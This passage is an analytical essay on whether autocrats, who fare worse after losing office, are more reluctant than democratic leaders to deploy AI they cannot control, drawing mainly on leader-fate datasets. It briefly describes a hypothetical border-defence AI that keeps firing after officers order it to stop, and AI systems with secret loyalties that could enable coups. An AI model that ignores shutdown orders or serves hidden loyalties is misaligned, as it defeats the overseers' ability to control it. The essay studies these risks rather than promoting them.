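# The fate of ousted leaders and their willingness to risk losing control of AI

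## The argument from personal exposure

The fate of political leaders after they lose office varies greatly between countries. Bashar al-Assad ruled Syria for 24 years, until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. He fled to Moscow, and in August 2026 a Damascus court sentenced him to death in his absence for crimes including killings and torture, according to Reuters' *Assad ruled Syria with iron fist before defeat in civil war* (2026). Rishi Sunak lost office as prime minister of the United Kingdom in the July 2024 general election. He was still a member of Parliament in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic* (2025). Since leaving office he has also taken roles at Goldman Sachs, the Hoover Institution at Stanford and a speakers' bureau, according to *Sunak, Rishi*, a page from ACOBA, the committee that advises former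 British ministers on new jobs.

The two men differ in more than the kind of state they led. Assad fought a long civil war, and international inquiries concluded that his forces used sarin and chlorine against rebel areas. His sentence therefore reflects what he did in office as well as how he left it. Still, the contrast raises the question of whether a leader who can expect a fate like Assad's would be more reluctant than one who can expect a fate like Sunak's to deploy AI systems that nobody can reliably control.

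If fear of what happens to ousted leaders makes autocrats less willing to risk losing control of AI, their governments have a reason to hold back from dangerous systems, whatever their rivals do. Other governments would be unwise to count on that restraint if the fear has no such effect.

### The four premises

The case for answering yes rests on four premises:

1. Autocrats suffer worse fates after losing office than democratic leaders do.
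2. Losing control of a powerful AI system would cost a leader office or life.
3. Fear of that outcome favours caution, and outweighs any help the system would give the leader in keeping office.
4. Leaders see the danger before they deploy the system.

The conclusion is that autocrats will be more averse than democratic leaders to deploying AI they cannot reliably control.

This comparison between two groups of leaders holds other things equal. A particular autocrat may be rash, badly advised or desperate, and the argument does not imply that autocracies are safe places to develop AI.

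The argument needs all four premises to hold. If autocrats can usually stay in office after an AI disaster, they have little reason to fear the harsh fate that follows losing it. A leader who does not notice the danger will not fear it either. A disaster that killed everyone in the country would kill an elected leader as surely as a dictator, so the difference in their prospects after office would not matter. The argument works best for disasters serious enough to remove a leader but limited enough that others survive to punish that leader.

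The premise about fear is the most open to doubt. Game Theory 101's *Leader Retirement*, a set of course notes, includes the lesson that an autocrat's life-or-death stakes must affect his decisions. That is hard to dispute, but the stakes could make him either more cautious or less. A leader who expects a harsh fate if ousted can choose a risky policy because it is his best remaining chance of keeping office, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection.

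### Leaders, regimes and exits

A leader here means the person who actually holds executive power in a state, whatever their title. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza used the same definition in *Introducing Archigos*, their dataset of the leaders of 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. They count Rafael Trujillo as leader of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942 because he still ran the country, although he was not formally president. They count the prime minister in parliamentary systems and generally the party chairman in communist states.

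An autocracy is a state whose leader does not hold office through fair, competitive elections. Assad, for example, succeeded his father as president of Syria when his father died in 2000. In a democracy, such elections decide who governs, as they did in Britain in July 2024.

Some autocracies are personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and appointments, rather than a party, army or royal family. Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko and Iraq under Saddam Hussein are standard examples. Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party was a different kind of autocracy, because the party outlasted each of its presidents. In a personalist regime, the person who decides whether to deploy an AI system also has the most to lose if it brings down the government, and few colleagues can overrule the decision.

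Sunak's election defeat was a regular exit, meaning a loss of office under the country's own rules. Voluntary retirement and term limits also produce regular exits. Assad's fall was an irregular exit, a loss of office that breaks those rules, usually by force, as in a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Goemans and colleagues have separate categories for natural death and for direct removal by another state, such as the 2003 invasion that drove out Saddam Hussein. They count a coup by domestic forces as an irregular exit even if another country reportedly arranged it, as in the overthrow of Mossadeq in Iran or Allende in Chile.

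A leader's post-tenure fate is whether they go unpunished or face exile, prison or death after losing office. The dataset covers only the first year, because its makers wanted to capture punishment for the leader's conduct in power and not for anything done later. Assad would count as an exile under that rule, since he was sentenced to death about twenty months after he fled.

### What it means to lose control

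Loss of control occurs when the people responsible for an AI system can no longer predict, constrain or stop what it does. For example, a government might put a system in charge of its border defences, and the system might keep firing after the responsible officers order it to stop. Controllability is how reliably those responsible for a system can direct, correct and shut it down.

The definition of "loss of control" is less settled in the literature than the phrase's frequent use suggests. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed a wide range of definitions and found that most concern a failure to constrain or oversee the AI itself, while few authors explain what control is. They propose a broader definition, in which being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through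 AI far less capable than any superintelligence, even if the AI gains control of nothing, because disruption alone can be enough.

The argument depends on both senses of "loss of control". The system's failure is a loss of control in the ordinary, narrow sense. The leader's fate depends on control in the broader sense, which is the ability to achieve the goal of remaining in power and alive. Chin and colleagues point out that control exists at different levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a government might lose control of an automated censorship program for a week and remain secure.

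They also observe that one group may control a situation in which another has lost control. This is a practical worry for an autocrat. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how small groups could use AI to seize power, lists AI systems with hard-to-detect secret loyalties among the risks. If a security chief could secretly command the army's AI, the system would be under human control, but the leader would still be in danger. Most writers on AI safety ask whether humans can control the system, but an autocrat also has to ask which humans control it.

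### Severity and personal exposure

It is easy to slide from the claim that autocrats suffer worse fates to the claim that they have more to fear from an AI failure. The second does not follow from the first. Severity is how bad a leader's fate is after losing office. Personal exposure also takes in how likely a failure is to cost the leader that office:

personal exposure = chance that a failure costs the leader office × severity of what follows

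In an invented example, the severity of a leader's fate after losing power runs from 0, a comfortable retirement, to 100, execution. An autocrat faces a severity of 80 and a democratic leader a severity of 10. If a serious AI failure has a 5 per cent chance of toppling the autocrat and a 50 per cent chance of toppling the democratic leader, multiplying severity by probability gives the autocrat an exposure of 4 and the democratic leader an exposure of 5. The autocrat is slightly less exposed to the failure, despite facing a much worse fate if toppled. At these severities, the autocrat is more exposed only if the autocrat's chance of being toppled is more than one eighth of the democratic leader's, which here means above 6.25 per cent.

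The argument can fail even if it is right about what happens to ousted leaders. Autocrats often control the press and the police, and they don't have to face voters on a fixed date. Those advantages may help them survive failures that would bring down an elected government.

Severity also varies within a single category of fate. *Bashar Assad's lonely Moscow exile* (Perry, 2026) describes Assad living under guard between a penthouse in Moscow's business district and a villa outside the capital, which is much better than prison in Damascus. A leader with a powerful ally willing to offer refuge has less to fear from losing power than one with nowhere to go, even if both expect to be driven out. Because the argument concerns decisions, what matters is the severity the leader expects when choosing whether to deploy a system. In 2020, for example, Assad could not have known exactly how his own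 case would end.

### Refusing a system and wanting to control it

A leader who fears losing control of an AI system can refuse to deploy it, or demand a more controllable version and deploy that widely. The state would use much more AI in the second case.

Autocrats have an unusually strong reason to prefer the second course. Forethought notes that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. Advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. *The Alignment Trap*, a forum post, makes a similar point about trust. Stalin could never be sure what his subordinates really thought, and the East German secret police relied on informants who made mistakes or changed sides. The post argues that AI might easily overcome such limits.

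If that is right, a reliably obedient system is worth more to an autocrat than to a prime minister whose civil service will work for whoever wins the next election. The autocrat perhaps also has more to lose if the AI fails, and so would be eager to use AI but selective about which systems to use.

The conclusion therefore applies only to systems that the leader cannot reliably control. Strong evidence against it would be an autocrat knowingly putting an unreliable system in charge of something that could end his rule, such as commanding his own guards, when a democratic leader in a similar position declined to. An autocracy's heavy use of facial recognition is not evidence against it, because the government can easily switch off cameras that misidentify people. Large spending on AI safety research would not count against it either, since a leader who fears losing control of AI may respond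 by trying to make it obey.

A leader who is wary of uncontrollable AI still has to judge whether a system is controllable, and the hope of replacing disloyal subordinates gives the leader a motive to believe that it is. Caution offers little protection if the leader mistakes a dangerous system for a controllable one.

### Where the argument comes from

The political half of the argument is older than the half about AI. After Anthony Downs set out the idea in 1957, scholars of politics commonly assumed that leaders choose policies to stay in office. They used this to explain why leaders start wars, comply with sanctions and promote economic growth, and when they call elections. They treated losing office as the outcome to avoid and paid little attention to what happened to leaders afterwards.

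How leaders weigh the risk of losing office probably depends on what they expect to happen to them afterward. Suppose two leaders each have a one-in-three chance of losing office if a policy fails. If they cared only about staying in office, they should weigh that risk the same way, which is hard to believe if one expects a pension and the other a firing squad.

In the 2000s political scientists began to use this difference in their explanations. In an early example, Hein Goemans (2000) found that the overall chance of losing office could not explain why governments fought the First World War for four years, but the fate German and Russian leaders expected could explain why they kept fighting a war they knew they were losing. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) argued more generally that leaders may choose policies for their effect on how they will lose office, as well as on whether they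 will, because the manner of leaving largely determines what happens to them. In his data, about 8 per cent of leaders who left in a regular manner suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80 per cent of those who left irregularly.

Goemans also offers a reason for the gap. People who seize power by coup have to worry that the old leader will rally supporters and return, so they have an incentive to exile, imprison or kill him. Election winners usually don't have this worry.

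Goemans and his colleagues on the leader dataset illustrated the difference with Wim Kok and Saddam Hussein. Kok, the Dutch prime minister, resigned over his country's responsibility in the Srebrenica massacre in Bosnia and went on to well-paid seats on company boards. Saddam had good reason to expect punishment if he fell. The researchers argue that actions that look reckless to an outsider could be rational for a leader in Saddam's position.

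The argument about AI depends on leaders caring about what happens to them after they lose power. If they cared only about how long they stayed in office, a harsher fate would give autocrats no extra reason for caution. Any difference between autocrats and democratic leaders would have to come from their chances of being toppled or from how much they valued the office itself.

Writers on AI later asked what leaders stand to lose from the technology, though the full argument seldom appears in print. The closest statements of it concern China. According to the South China Morning Post, Elon Musk said in July 2023 that he had warned senior Chinese leaders that a digital superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could usurp the Communist Party's power. Tangermann, in *Wake Up Sheeple*, quotes Musk's explanation of why the warning affected them: "No government wants to find itself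 unseated by a digital superintelligence."

The AI scientist Max Tegmark went further in an interview for CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). He said the Chinese government wants to stay in control, so it would have an incentive not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work) even if the United States did not exist. He also retold the story of Musk's warning. By his account, the officials reacted strongly, some had not considered the danger before, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month.

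This is thin evidence that fear changed policy. The story is second-hand, and CNBC could not get an immediate comment from China's foreign ministry. A month is also very little time for a conversation to produce a set of regulations. If the story is accurate, it even weakens the premise that leaders see the danger for themselves, since a visiting businessman apparently had to point it out to some senior officials.

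Researchers on authoritarian politics have studied a different risk. In the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, the researcher Anastasopoulos describes the choice facing a government that uses AI to predict who will oppose it. If the system flags too few people, real opponents organise unnoticed, but if it flags too many, as China's monitoring did under its zero-COVID policy, the government provokes unrest among people who had posed no threat. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls the resulting cycles of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". These dangers to a leader are real, but they come from bad predictions by a system that still does what its operators intend. The historian Yuval Noah Harari comes closer to the second premise when he claims that dictators are more vulnerable to AI than democracies are.

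Musk and Tegmark describe a threat to the Party's rule, which is different from a threat to its leader personally. In a personalist regime, the two are nearly the same. In a party regime, senior colleagues could respond to an AI disaster by removing the leader and keeping power themselves, so the leader might be ruined by a failure that the Party survived. Conversely, a leader close to retirement might accept a risk to the Party that would materialize only after he had gone.

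## What happens to leaders after they lose office

Autocrats fare worse after losing office than democratic leaders do, so the first premise holds on average. Of the autocrats who lost office between 1919 and 2004, about 41 per cent suffered exile, prison or violent death within a year, compared with about 7 per cent of democratic leaders. But those autocrats ranged from generals shot by rival officers to a Soviet leader who retired to a country house outside Moscow. The 41 per cent also includes leaders who went into exile but soon returned home. Only a few autocracies could deploy the most capable AI, and most of their former leaders have fared better than the average autocrat.

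### How the Archigos dataset records a fate

Nearly every figure on this subject comes from Archigos, the dataset that Goemans and colleagues compiled. If a leader suffered several punishments in the first year after leaving office, they record only the most severe. They count refuge in a foreign embassy as exile, because they treat an embassy as foreign soil. They count house arrest as imprisonment, so a month confined at home gets the same code as a life sentence in prison.

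Goemans and colleagues treat a leader's post-tenure fate as missing if the leader died in office or within six months of leaving it. Houari Boumediene, for example, had no post-tenure fate to record because he ruled Algeria from 1965 until he died of a rare blood disease in 1978 (American Foreign Policy Council, *Dictator Demise Study*, 2019). The rule seems to apply only to natural deaths, since they list death as the fate of Pakistan's General Zia ul-Haq, who died in an unexplained plane crash in 1988 while still president.

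Many autocrats intend to rule until they die. Those who succeed escape punishment, but the figures don't include them among the unpunished. The figures therefore describe the risks facing an autocrat who loses office, and overstate the risks facing one who has just taken it.

### Autocrats and democratic leaders compared

Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans used these records in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010) to compare the two groups between 1919 and 2004:

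| Worst fate within a year | Autocrats (1,059 exits) | Democratic leaders (763 exits) |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 59% | 93% |
| Exile | 23% | 3% |
| Prison | 12% | 3% |
| Death | 7% | 1% |

Autocrats who lost office were about six times as likely to be punished as democratic leaders who did. The difference in deaths looks even larger, but that ratio is very rough because 1 per cent of 763 is only about eight people.

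Most ousted autocrats were alive, free and still in their own country a year after losing office. This is easy to forget because writers on the subject tend to use Saddam Hussein or Muammar Gaddafi as examples.

The table also counts exits, and unstable countries have far more of them. Over thirty years, a country with a coup every two years contributes fifteen exits, while a country whose ruler lasts the whole period contributes one. The 41 per cent therefore disproportionately reflects weak and violent states. In Haiti, for example, Goemans and colleagues found that 64 per cent of former leaders were punished. Between 1908 and 1915, eight Haitian presidents in a row met with exile, prison or a violent death. Those exits came too early for Debs and Goemans's table, but the same problem affects later ones.

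### How much the manner of exit explains

Autocrats might fare worse because of the kind of state they ran or because of the way they left office. Goemans found that 8 per cent of leaders who left by regular means were punished, compared with 80 per cent of those who left irregularly, which suggests that the way they left matters a great deal. Among those who left irregularly, 41 per cent went into exile, 22 per cent went to prison and 18 per cent died. Of the 1,298 leaders who left by regular means, only one died violently.

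A rough calculation suggests that the manner of exit accounts for most of the gap in punishment rates between autocrats and democratic leaders. Goemans counted 473 irregular exits among 1,802 between 1919 and 2003, nearly the same set of leaders that he and Debs later divided by regime. If all 473 happened in autocracies, about 45 per cent of autocratic exits would have been irregular. If 80 per cent of those leaders were punished, along with 8 per cent of the autocrats who left regularly, the overall rate for autocrats would be 40 per cent. Democratic leaders, who would all have left regularly, would have a rate of 8 per cent. The actual rates are 41 and 7 per cent, so under this assumption the manner of exit explains nearly all of the gap.

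The assumption is too strong, because coups have also toppled elected leaders, including Salvador Allende in Chile. If one irregular exit in ten happened in a democracy, the same method gives 37 per cent for autocrats and 12 per cent for democratic leaders, a difference of about 25 percentage points. This is a little under three-quarters of the actual gap.

Even so, the gap is real. Autocrats often leave irregularly because their systems offer few other ways to remove them. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a finding by Frantz and Stein that coups account for roughly a third of all exits in autocracies, more than any other kind. Goemans and colleagues found that leaders who came to power irregularly were more than three times as likely to lose it irregularly.

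The danger to an autocrat from a failed policy, including a failed AI system, depends more on who could remove him than on how autocrats fare in general. If senior colleagues can vote to retire him, his prospects may not be much worse than those of a defeated prime minister, but they are far worse if only soldiers or a crowd can remove him.

### Which autocrats fare worst

An ousted autocrat's fate depends a good deal on the type of autocracy he led. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz combined the Archigos fates with their own classification of 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They classified each regime by whether a ruling party, a royal family, the military as an institution, or one man controlled policy, the choice of leaders and the security services. A general's regime counts as military if other generals can restrain him and as personalist if they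 can't. One sign of a personalist regime that the researchers looked for was whether he had jailed or killed fellow officers.

In personalist regimes, 69 per cent of leaders faced exile, prison or death after losing office. In dominant-party regimes 37 per cent did, and the rates for monarchs and military rulers fell in between. Even the dominant-party rate is about five times the rate for democratic leaders in Debs and Goemans's table, although the figures cover different periods.

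A leader is also less likely to be punished after losing office if his regime survives. Geddes and colleagues found this for every type of regime except military ones. A monarch's risk was nearly half as great if the monarchy survived, though there were few cases. Their explanation is that former allies decide a leader's fate if the regime survives, and enemies decide it if the regime falls. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime.

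When a regime falls, its leader's prospects depend on what replaces it. After the collapse of a dominant-party regime, 80 per cent of leaders escaped punishment if a democracy followed, but only 36 per cent did if a new autocracy followed. The figures for military regimes were 63 and 37 per cent. Leaders of personalist regimes fared worst in both cases, with 36 per cent escaping punishment under a democracy and 16 per cent under a new autocracy. Geddes and colleagues suggest that this is because such leaders lack a party or a professional army that could outlast the regime and hold the new government to a promise of immunity.

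Debs found a similar pattern in killings between 1946 and 2004, according to Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* Successors killed 28 of the 203 military dictators (14 per cent) and 21 of the 275 other dictators (8 per cent) who were followed by another dictator, but none of the 51 military dictators or 45 others who were followed by a democracy. If those 96 had faced the same risk as dictators followed by another dictator, successors would have killed about ten of them, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

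The figure of zero depends slightly on who counts as the outgoing dictator. Goemans and colleagues pair Zia's death in August 1988 with Pakistan's return to democracy that November, which would raise the count to one. They also found that a transition to democracy does not reliably protect rulers from lesser punishments. In 16 of 56 transitions between 1974 and 2004, the previous ruler went into exile or to prison.

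In *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?* (2016), Debs argues that military dictators remain a threat to whoever replaces them because they are specialists in violence. Elections make that skill less useful for winning office, so a new democratic government has less reason to fear them. This is plausible, but dictators who could bargain for a safe retirement also had more reason to allow elections. That bargaining position probably explains some of the safety of those who handed over to democracies.

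An autocrat can seldom count on a democratic successor. In Geddes and colleagues' data, fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy.

### Whether exile is a punishment

In Debs and Goemans's table, more than half of the autocrats counted as punished went into exile. If exile is comfortable, the table overstates how bad losing office is.

Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, argue that scholars have been wrong to group exile with prison and execution. They tracked 91 leaders who went into exile after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014, following them well beyond the one-year window. Of these, 58 per cent eventually went home. Excluding those still abroad when the data ended, 68 per cent returned and 32 per cent died in exile. Assassins killed only two of those who died abroad, Juan José Torres of Bolivia and Anastasio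 Somoza of Nicaragua.

Leaders who go into exile have very different experiences. After a coup in 1970, Bolivia's Alfredo Ovando Candia spent a single day in the Argentine embassy. Goukouni Oueddei of Chad, whom rebels defeated in 1982, stayed away for more than 27 years. Those who returned had spent an average of about six and a half years in exile. Archbishop Makarios of Cyprus went back as president five months after the coup of 1974. France refused entry to Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia in 2011. Saudi Arabia took him in but banned him from politics, and a Tunisian court sentenced him to life in prison. He died in exile in 2019.

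The published version of this research, *Life after exile* (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa 2025), makes the stronger claim that the majority of exiled leaders eventually return home and "resume power". The figures in the 2022 version don't support that if power means leading the country. Of the 53 leaders who had returned by then, 58 per cent (about 31) regained some public office, generously defined to include a ministry or the leadership of a party, and 19 per cent (about 10) became head of state again. Those groups are 34 per cent and 11 per cent of all 91 exiles. Even if they did not overlap, they would total 41 people, which is less than half of the exiles.

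Ousted leaders who return to power are not always safe either. João Bernardo Vieira of Guinea-Bissau went into exile in 1999 after losing a civil war. He came home under an amnesty and won the presidency again in 2005, but soldiers murdered him in 2009.

If exile is not counted as a bad outcome, about 18 per cent of autocrats went to prison or died, compared with about 4 per cent of democratic leaders. (The rounded shares for autocrats add up to 19, but because of rounding that whole column adds up to 101.) The gap narrows from 34 percentage points to 14, and the autocrats' risk drops from about six times that of democratic leaders to between four and five times. The first premise still holds, although about four out of five ousted autocrats avoided prison and death for at least a year.

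But excluding exile entirely goes too far. Many leaders fled because they would otherwise have been imprisoned or executed, and an autocrat can't be sure that he will escape or that another country will take him in. About a third of the exiles in Kubota and colleagues' data had to change their host country, and about a third faced prosecution at home.

Exile may also have become harder to arrange. Kubota and colleagues cite Daniel Krcmaric's argument that exile has declined since the late 1990s because foreign governments and international courts now pursue leaders for human rights abuses, so a refuge no longer guarantees safety. They take him to predict that leaders who went into exile after the late 1990s would have better human rights records than earlier exiles, but in their data the later exiles' records were no better.

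How exile is scored matters less for comparing leaders' personal exposure than the dispute suggests. Suppose exile scores 30 on a severity scale from 0 to 100, prison 60 and death 100. Applied to Debs and Goemans's shares, these invented weights give an average severity of about 21 for an autocrat who loses office and about 4 for a democratic leader. If exile scores 0, the averages fall to about 14 and 3. In both cases, the autocrat's average is between five and six times the democratic leader's. An AI failure would then expose the autocrat to more harm, on average, as long as his chance of being toppled by it was more than about a fifth of the democratic leader's.

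### Former leaders of the Soviet Union and China

Averages over a thousand exits include countries such as Haiti and Chad, which are not close to deploying the world's most capable AI. China might deploy it, since it has a much stronger AI industry than any other autocracy. Its leader heads a ruling party that took power in 1949. The closest historical comparison is the Soviet Union, which was also a nuclear-armed, technically advanced state under a communist party.

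Six top leaders of the Soviet Union and China died in office: Lenin, Stalin, Brezhnev, Andropov, Chernenko and Mao. By a generous count, nine others lost or gave up power while alive.

| Leader | How he left power | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Georgy Malenkov | Colleagues forced him out as premier in 1955 | Sent to run a power station in Kazakhstan in 1957; died in 1988 |
| Nikita Khrushchev | Colleagues removed him in October 1964 | Lived on a pension, under watch; died in 1971 |
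| Mikhail Gorbachev | Resigned in December 1991 as the Soviet Union dissolved | Stayed in Russia and ran for president in 1996; died in 2022 |
| Hua Guofeng | Eased out in 1980 and 1981 | Kept a seat on the Central Committee until 2002; died in 2008 |
| Hu Yaobang | Forced to resign as general secretary in January 1987 | Kept his seat on the Politburo; died in April 1989 |
| Zhao Ziyang | Dismissed as general secretary in June 1989 | House arrest until his death in 2005 |
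| Deng Xiaoping | Gave up his last posts in 1989 and 1990 | Remained influential; died in 1997 |
| Jiang Zemin | Retired in stages between 2002 and 2005 | Remained influential for years; died in 2022 |
| Hu Jintao | Retired in 2012 and 2013 | Attendants led him out of the 2022 party congress while foreign journalists filmed |

Only Zhao, who had opposed the use of troops against the Tiananmen protesters, suffered anything that would count as punishment in Archigos. Malenkov's posting to Kazakhstan was a humiliation, but it would not count because it came two years after he lost the premiership and he never left the Soviet Union.

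Whether Zhao belongs in the table is debatable. He was general secretary, so he would count under the usual Archigos rule for communist states, but Deng actually held power in 1989. If Deng was the real leader throughout the 1980s, neither Hu Yaobang nor Zhao counts, and none of the remaining seven was punished.

These numbers are small. If each of the nine leaders had faced the 37 per cent risk that Geddes and colleagues found for dominant-party regimes, there would still have been about a one in ten chance that no more than one of them would have been punished. With seven leaders and no punishments, the chance is about one in 25. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that losing power has been safer in the two great communist states than in dominant-party regimes generally.

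A Chinese leader might not find the record reassuring. Eight of the nine left while the party remained in control, so former colleagues decided their fates. Gorbachev, the exception, was luckier than some of his counterparts in Eastern Europe. Goemans and colleagues record no punishment for the last communist rulers they list in Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia. But Todor Zhivkov of Bulgaria was soon arrested, Erich Honecker of East Germany ended up in exile, and a firing squad shot Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania on Christmas Day 1989. If a disaster removed the whole party from power, China's leader would be in a position more like that of these Eastern European rulers than Khrushchev's.

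The table also leaves out people who came close to the top. Stalin's successors had his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, shot in 1953. Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state and for a time Mao's expected successor, died in custody in 1969. A politician who has spent a lifetime in such a party will remember these cases as well as the ousted leaders who received pensions.

Xi Jinping leads a different kind of regime from Hu Jintao's. China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and under Xi a court sentenced Zhou Yongkang, a former member of the party's highest committee, to life in prison. Geddes and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between dominant-party and personalist regimes is a matter of degree. A leader who gathers power makes enemies and weakens the colleagues who might otherwise have let him retire in peace. Xi's prospects after office are probably worse than his predecessors'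 were, though nobody can quantify the difference.

The Gulf monarchies are also buying computing power for AI on a large scale. Geddes and colleagues observe that ruling families seldom arrest or kill a monarch they replace. Saudi Arabia's royal family, for example, deposed King Saud in 1964, and he died in Athens five years later. Gulf monarchs seem to have more to fear from the end of the monarchy than from their relatives.

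The wider averages are still relevant to less advanced AI. A government can lose control of a system that is not the most capable in the world, and many personalist rulers could buy one capable enough to run border control or a police force.

### Leaders who have fallen since 2024

The most recent version of *Archigos* ends on 31 December 2015, so it includes none of the dramatic falls of the past two years.

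Assad's comfortable life in Moscow seems to fit the idea of exile as a "golden parachute", according to Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end* (2026). But he has been sentenced to death, so he can't safely go home while the present government lasts. Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh is in a similar position. She fled to India in August 2024 after her security forces failed to put down a student-led uprising, and in November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence over the killing of protesters. Both sentences came too late for the one-year window, so both leaders would count only as exiles.

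Foreign governments removed two other autocrats in 2026. American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas in January and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, air strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Goemans and colleagues list 72 leaders deposed by another state between 1875 and 2004. Only one was killed, while 39 went into exile and 16 went to prison.

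These four leaders are well known because their falls were spectacular, so they should not be treated as a sample. Hun Sen of Cambodia, by contrast, handed the premiership to his son in 2023 and later became president of the Senate. A foreign enemy removed Maduro and Khamenei by force, so their cases are also weak evidence about what happens to an autocrat whose own policy goes wrong. They may still have made other autocrats more fearful, because autocrats probably base their expectations more on vivid recent examples than on averages going back to 1919.

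Former leaders of democracies have been going to prison too. A court in Seoul sentenced Yoon Suk Yeol to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection when he declared martial law in December 2024. Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced Jair Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in September 2025 for plotting to stay in power after he lost the 2022 election. A French court convicted Nicolas Sarkozy of criminal conspiracy over Libyan funding for his 2007 campaign. He entered a Paris prison in October 2025 and spent about three weeks there before a court released him pending his appeal. A Peruvian court sentenced Alejandro Toledo to more than 20 years in October 2024 for taking bribes.

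Most of these punishments came too long after the leader left office to appear in Archigos. Yoon would count, because he was back in custody within months of his removal in April 2025. But Bolsonaro was sentenced more than two and a half years after leaving office, and Toledo eighteen years after. Sarkozy went to prison more than thirteen years after he left office. The true share of democratic leaders who end up in prison is therefore higher than the 3 per cent in Debs and Goemans's table.

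A longer window would raise the figure for autocrats as well. Joseph Kabila stepped down as president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in January 2019 after an election, and would have counted as unpunished. In September 2025 a military court sentenced him to death in his absence for treason and war crimes. But a longer window would also include many exiles' returns home. Nobody has recalculated the whole comparison with a longer window, so it is unclear whether the gap between autocrats and democratic leaders would grow or shrink.

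For the argument about AI, the reasons for punishment matter as much as the rate. Yoon, Bolsonaro, Sarkozy and Toledo were all convicted of crimes after trials in which they could defend themselves and appeal. A democratic leader can largely avoid that danger by obeying the law. An ousted autocrat may have committed far worse crimes, as Assad did, but he can also be imprisoned or killed simply because his successor fears his return, however well he behaved in office. If an AI system failed disastrously, a prime minister who had approved it in good faith could expect a public inquiry and perhaps a lost election, while an autocrat who had approved the same system would have to worry that his successor would imprison or kill him.

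## How often a policy failure costs a leader office

Autocrats probably have less to fear from an AI accident that harms only the public than from one that cripples their army or police. Military defeat more than doubles an autocrat's risk of losing office. Natural disasters raise it only modestly, and the death toll makes little difference. For democratic leaders the pattern is almost the reverse. The premise that a leader who loses control of AI would also lose office therefore holds only for some failures.

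### The break-even chance of removal

Debs and Goemans quote the political scientist Kenneth Schultz's observation that dictators seldom lose office but suffer heavily when they do. We can calculate how rarely dictators must lose office to offset the harsher punishment.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that a serious policy failure removes a democratic leader half the time. Since 7 per cent of democratic leaders are punished after losing office, the failure carries a 3.5 per cent risk of punishment. For autocrats the rate is 41 per cent, so an autocrat runs the same risk if the failure removes him about 8.5 per cent of the time. For leaders removed irregularly the rate is 80 per cent, and a chance of removal of about 4.4 per cent carries the same risk.

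The same sum for other groups, using the shares from the previous section, gives very different answers:

| Leader | Share punished after losing office | Break-even chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Any leader forced out irregularly | 80% | 4.4% |
| Leader of a personalist regime | 69% | 5.1% |
| Average autocrat | 41% | 8.5% |
| Leader of a dominant-party regime | 37% | 9.5% |
| Top Soviet or Chinese leader | 1 in 9 | 32% |

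The last row is based on nine people, so it is very rough. Even so, a Chinese leader whose colleagues would let him retire seems to be in no more danger than a prime minister unless the failure has about a one in three chance of toppling him.

All these break-even figures would halve if the failure removed a democratic leader a quarter of the time instead of half.

The relevant figure is how much a policy failure raises a leader's chance of losing office. A leader who would be out of office next month anyway has little to lose from a disaster today, so a useful baseline is how often leaders lose office in an ordinary year.

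### Yearly ouster rates

Geddes and colleagues calculated the share of autocrats who lost office each year, leaving out natural deaths and foreign invasions. The rate was about 5 per cent for monarchs, a bit higher for leaders of dominant-party regimes, and 16 to 20 per cent for military rulers, depending on the dataset. The true rates are higher because the researchers counted only leaders who were in power on 1 January, and so missed anyone who took and lost power within the same year.

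Schultz's observation therefore fits kings and party leaders much better than generals. A ruler with a steady 5 per cent risk of losing office each year has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting a decade, compared with about 14 per cent if the yearly risk is 18 per cent.

In monarchies and dominant-party regimes, leaders lose office much more often than regimes collapse. Only about 2 per cent of monarchies collapse each year. In personalist regimes the two rates are similar, because the regime seldom outlasts its ruler. This puts personalist rulers at greater risk, since leaders usually fare worse when the regime falls with them.

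Goemans estimated the risks of regular and irregular removal separately. An autocrat who came to power regularly and stayed at peace was almost certain to avoid regular removal for five years, although the margins of error on that estimate are very wide. His chance of irregular removal rose from about 3 per cent after one year to 14 per cent after five. The leader of a parliamentary democracy had about a 5 per cent chance of irregular removal after five years. An autocrat is less likely than a prime minister to lose office, but more likely to be removed irregularly, which usually ends in punishment.

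Studies of failure generally report how much a failure multiplies a leader's ordinary risk of losing office. A failure that doubles this risk adds about 5 percentage points a year for a monarch, but 16 to 20 for a military ruler, whose ordinary risk is higher.

### Military defeat

Wars provide some of the best evidence on policy failure, because there have been many of them and they often have a clear loser. Debs and Goemans used a survival model to estimate how different events change a leader's hazard, which is the rate at which leaders still in office at a given moment lose office. Defeat in war multiplied an autocrat's hazard by about 2.3 (the coefficient is 0.843, and *e* to that power is 2.3). It had no statistically significant effect on a democratic leader's hazard.

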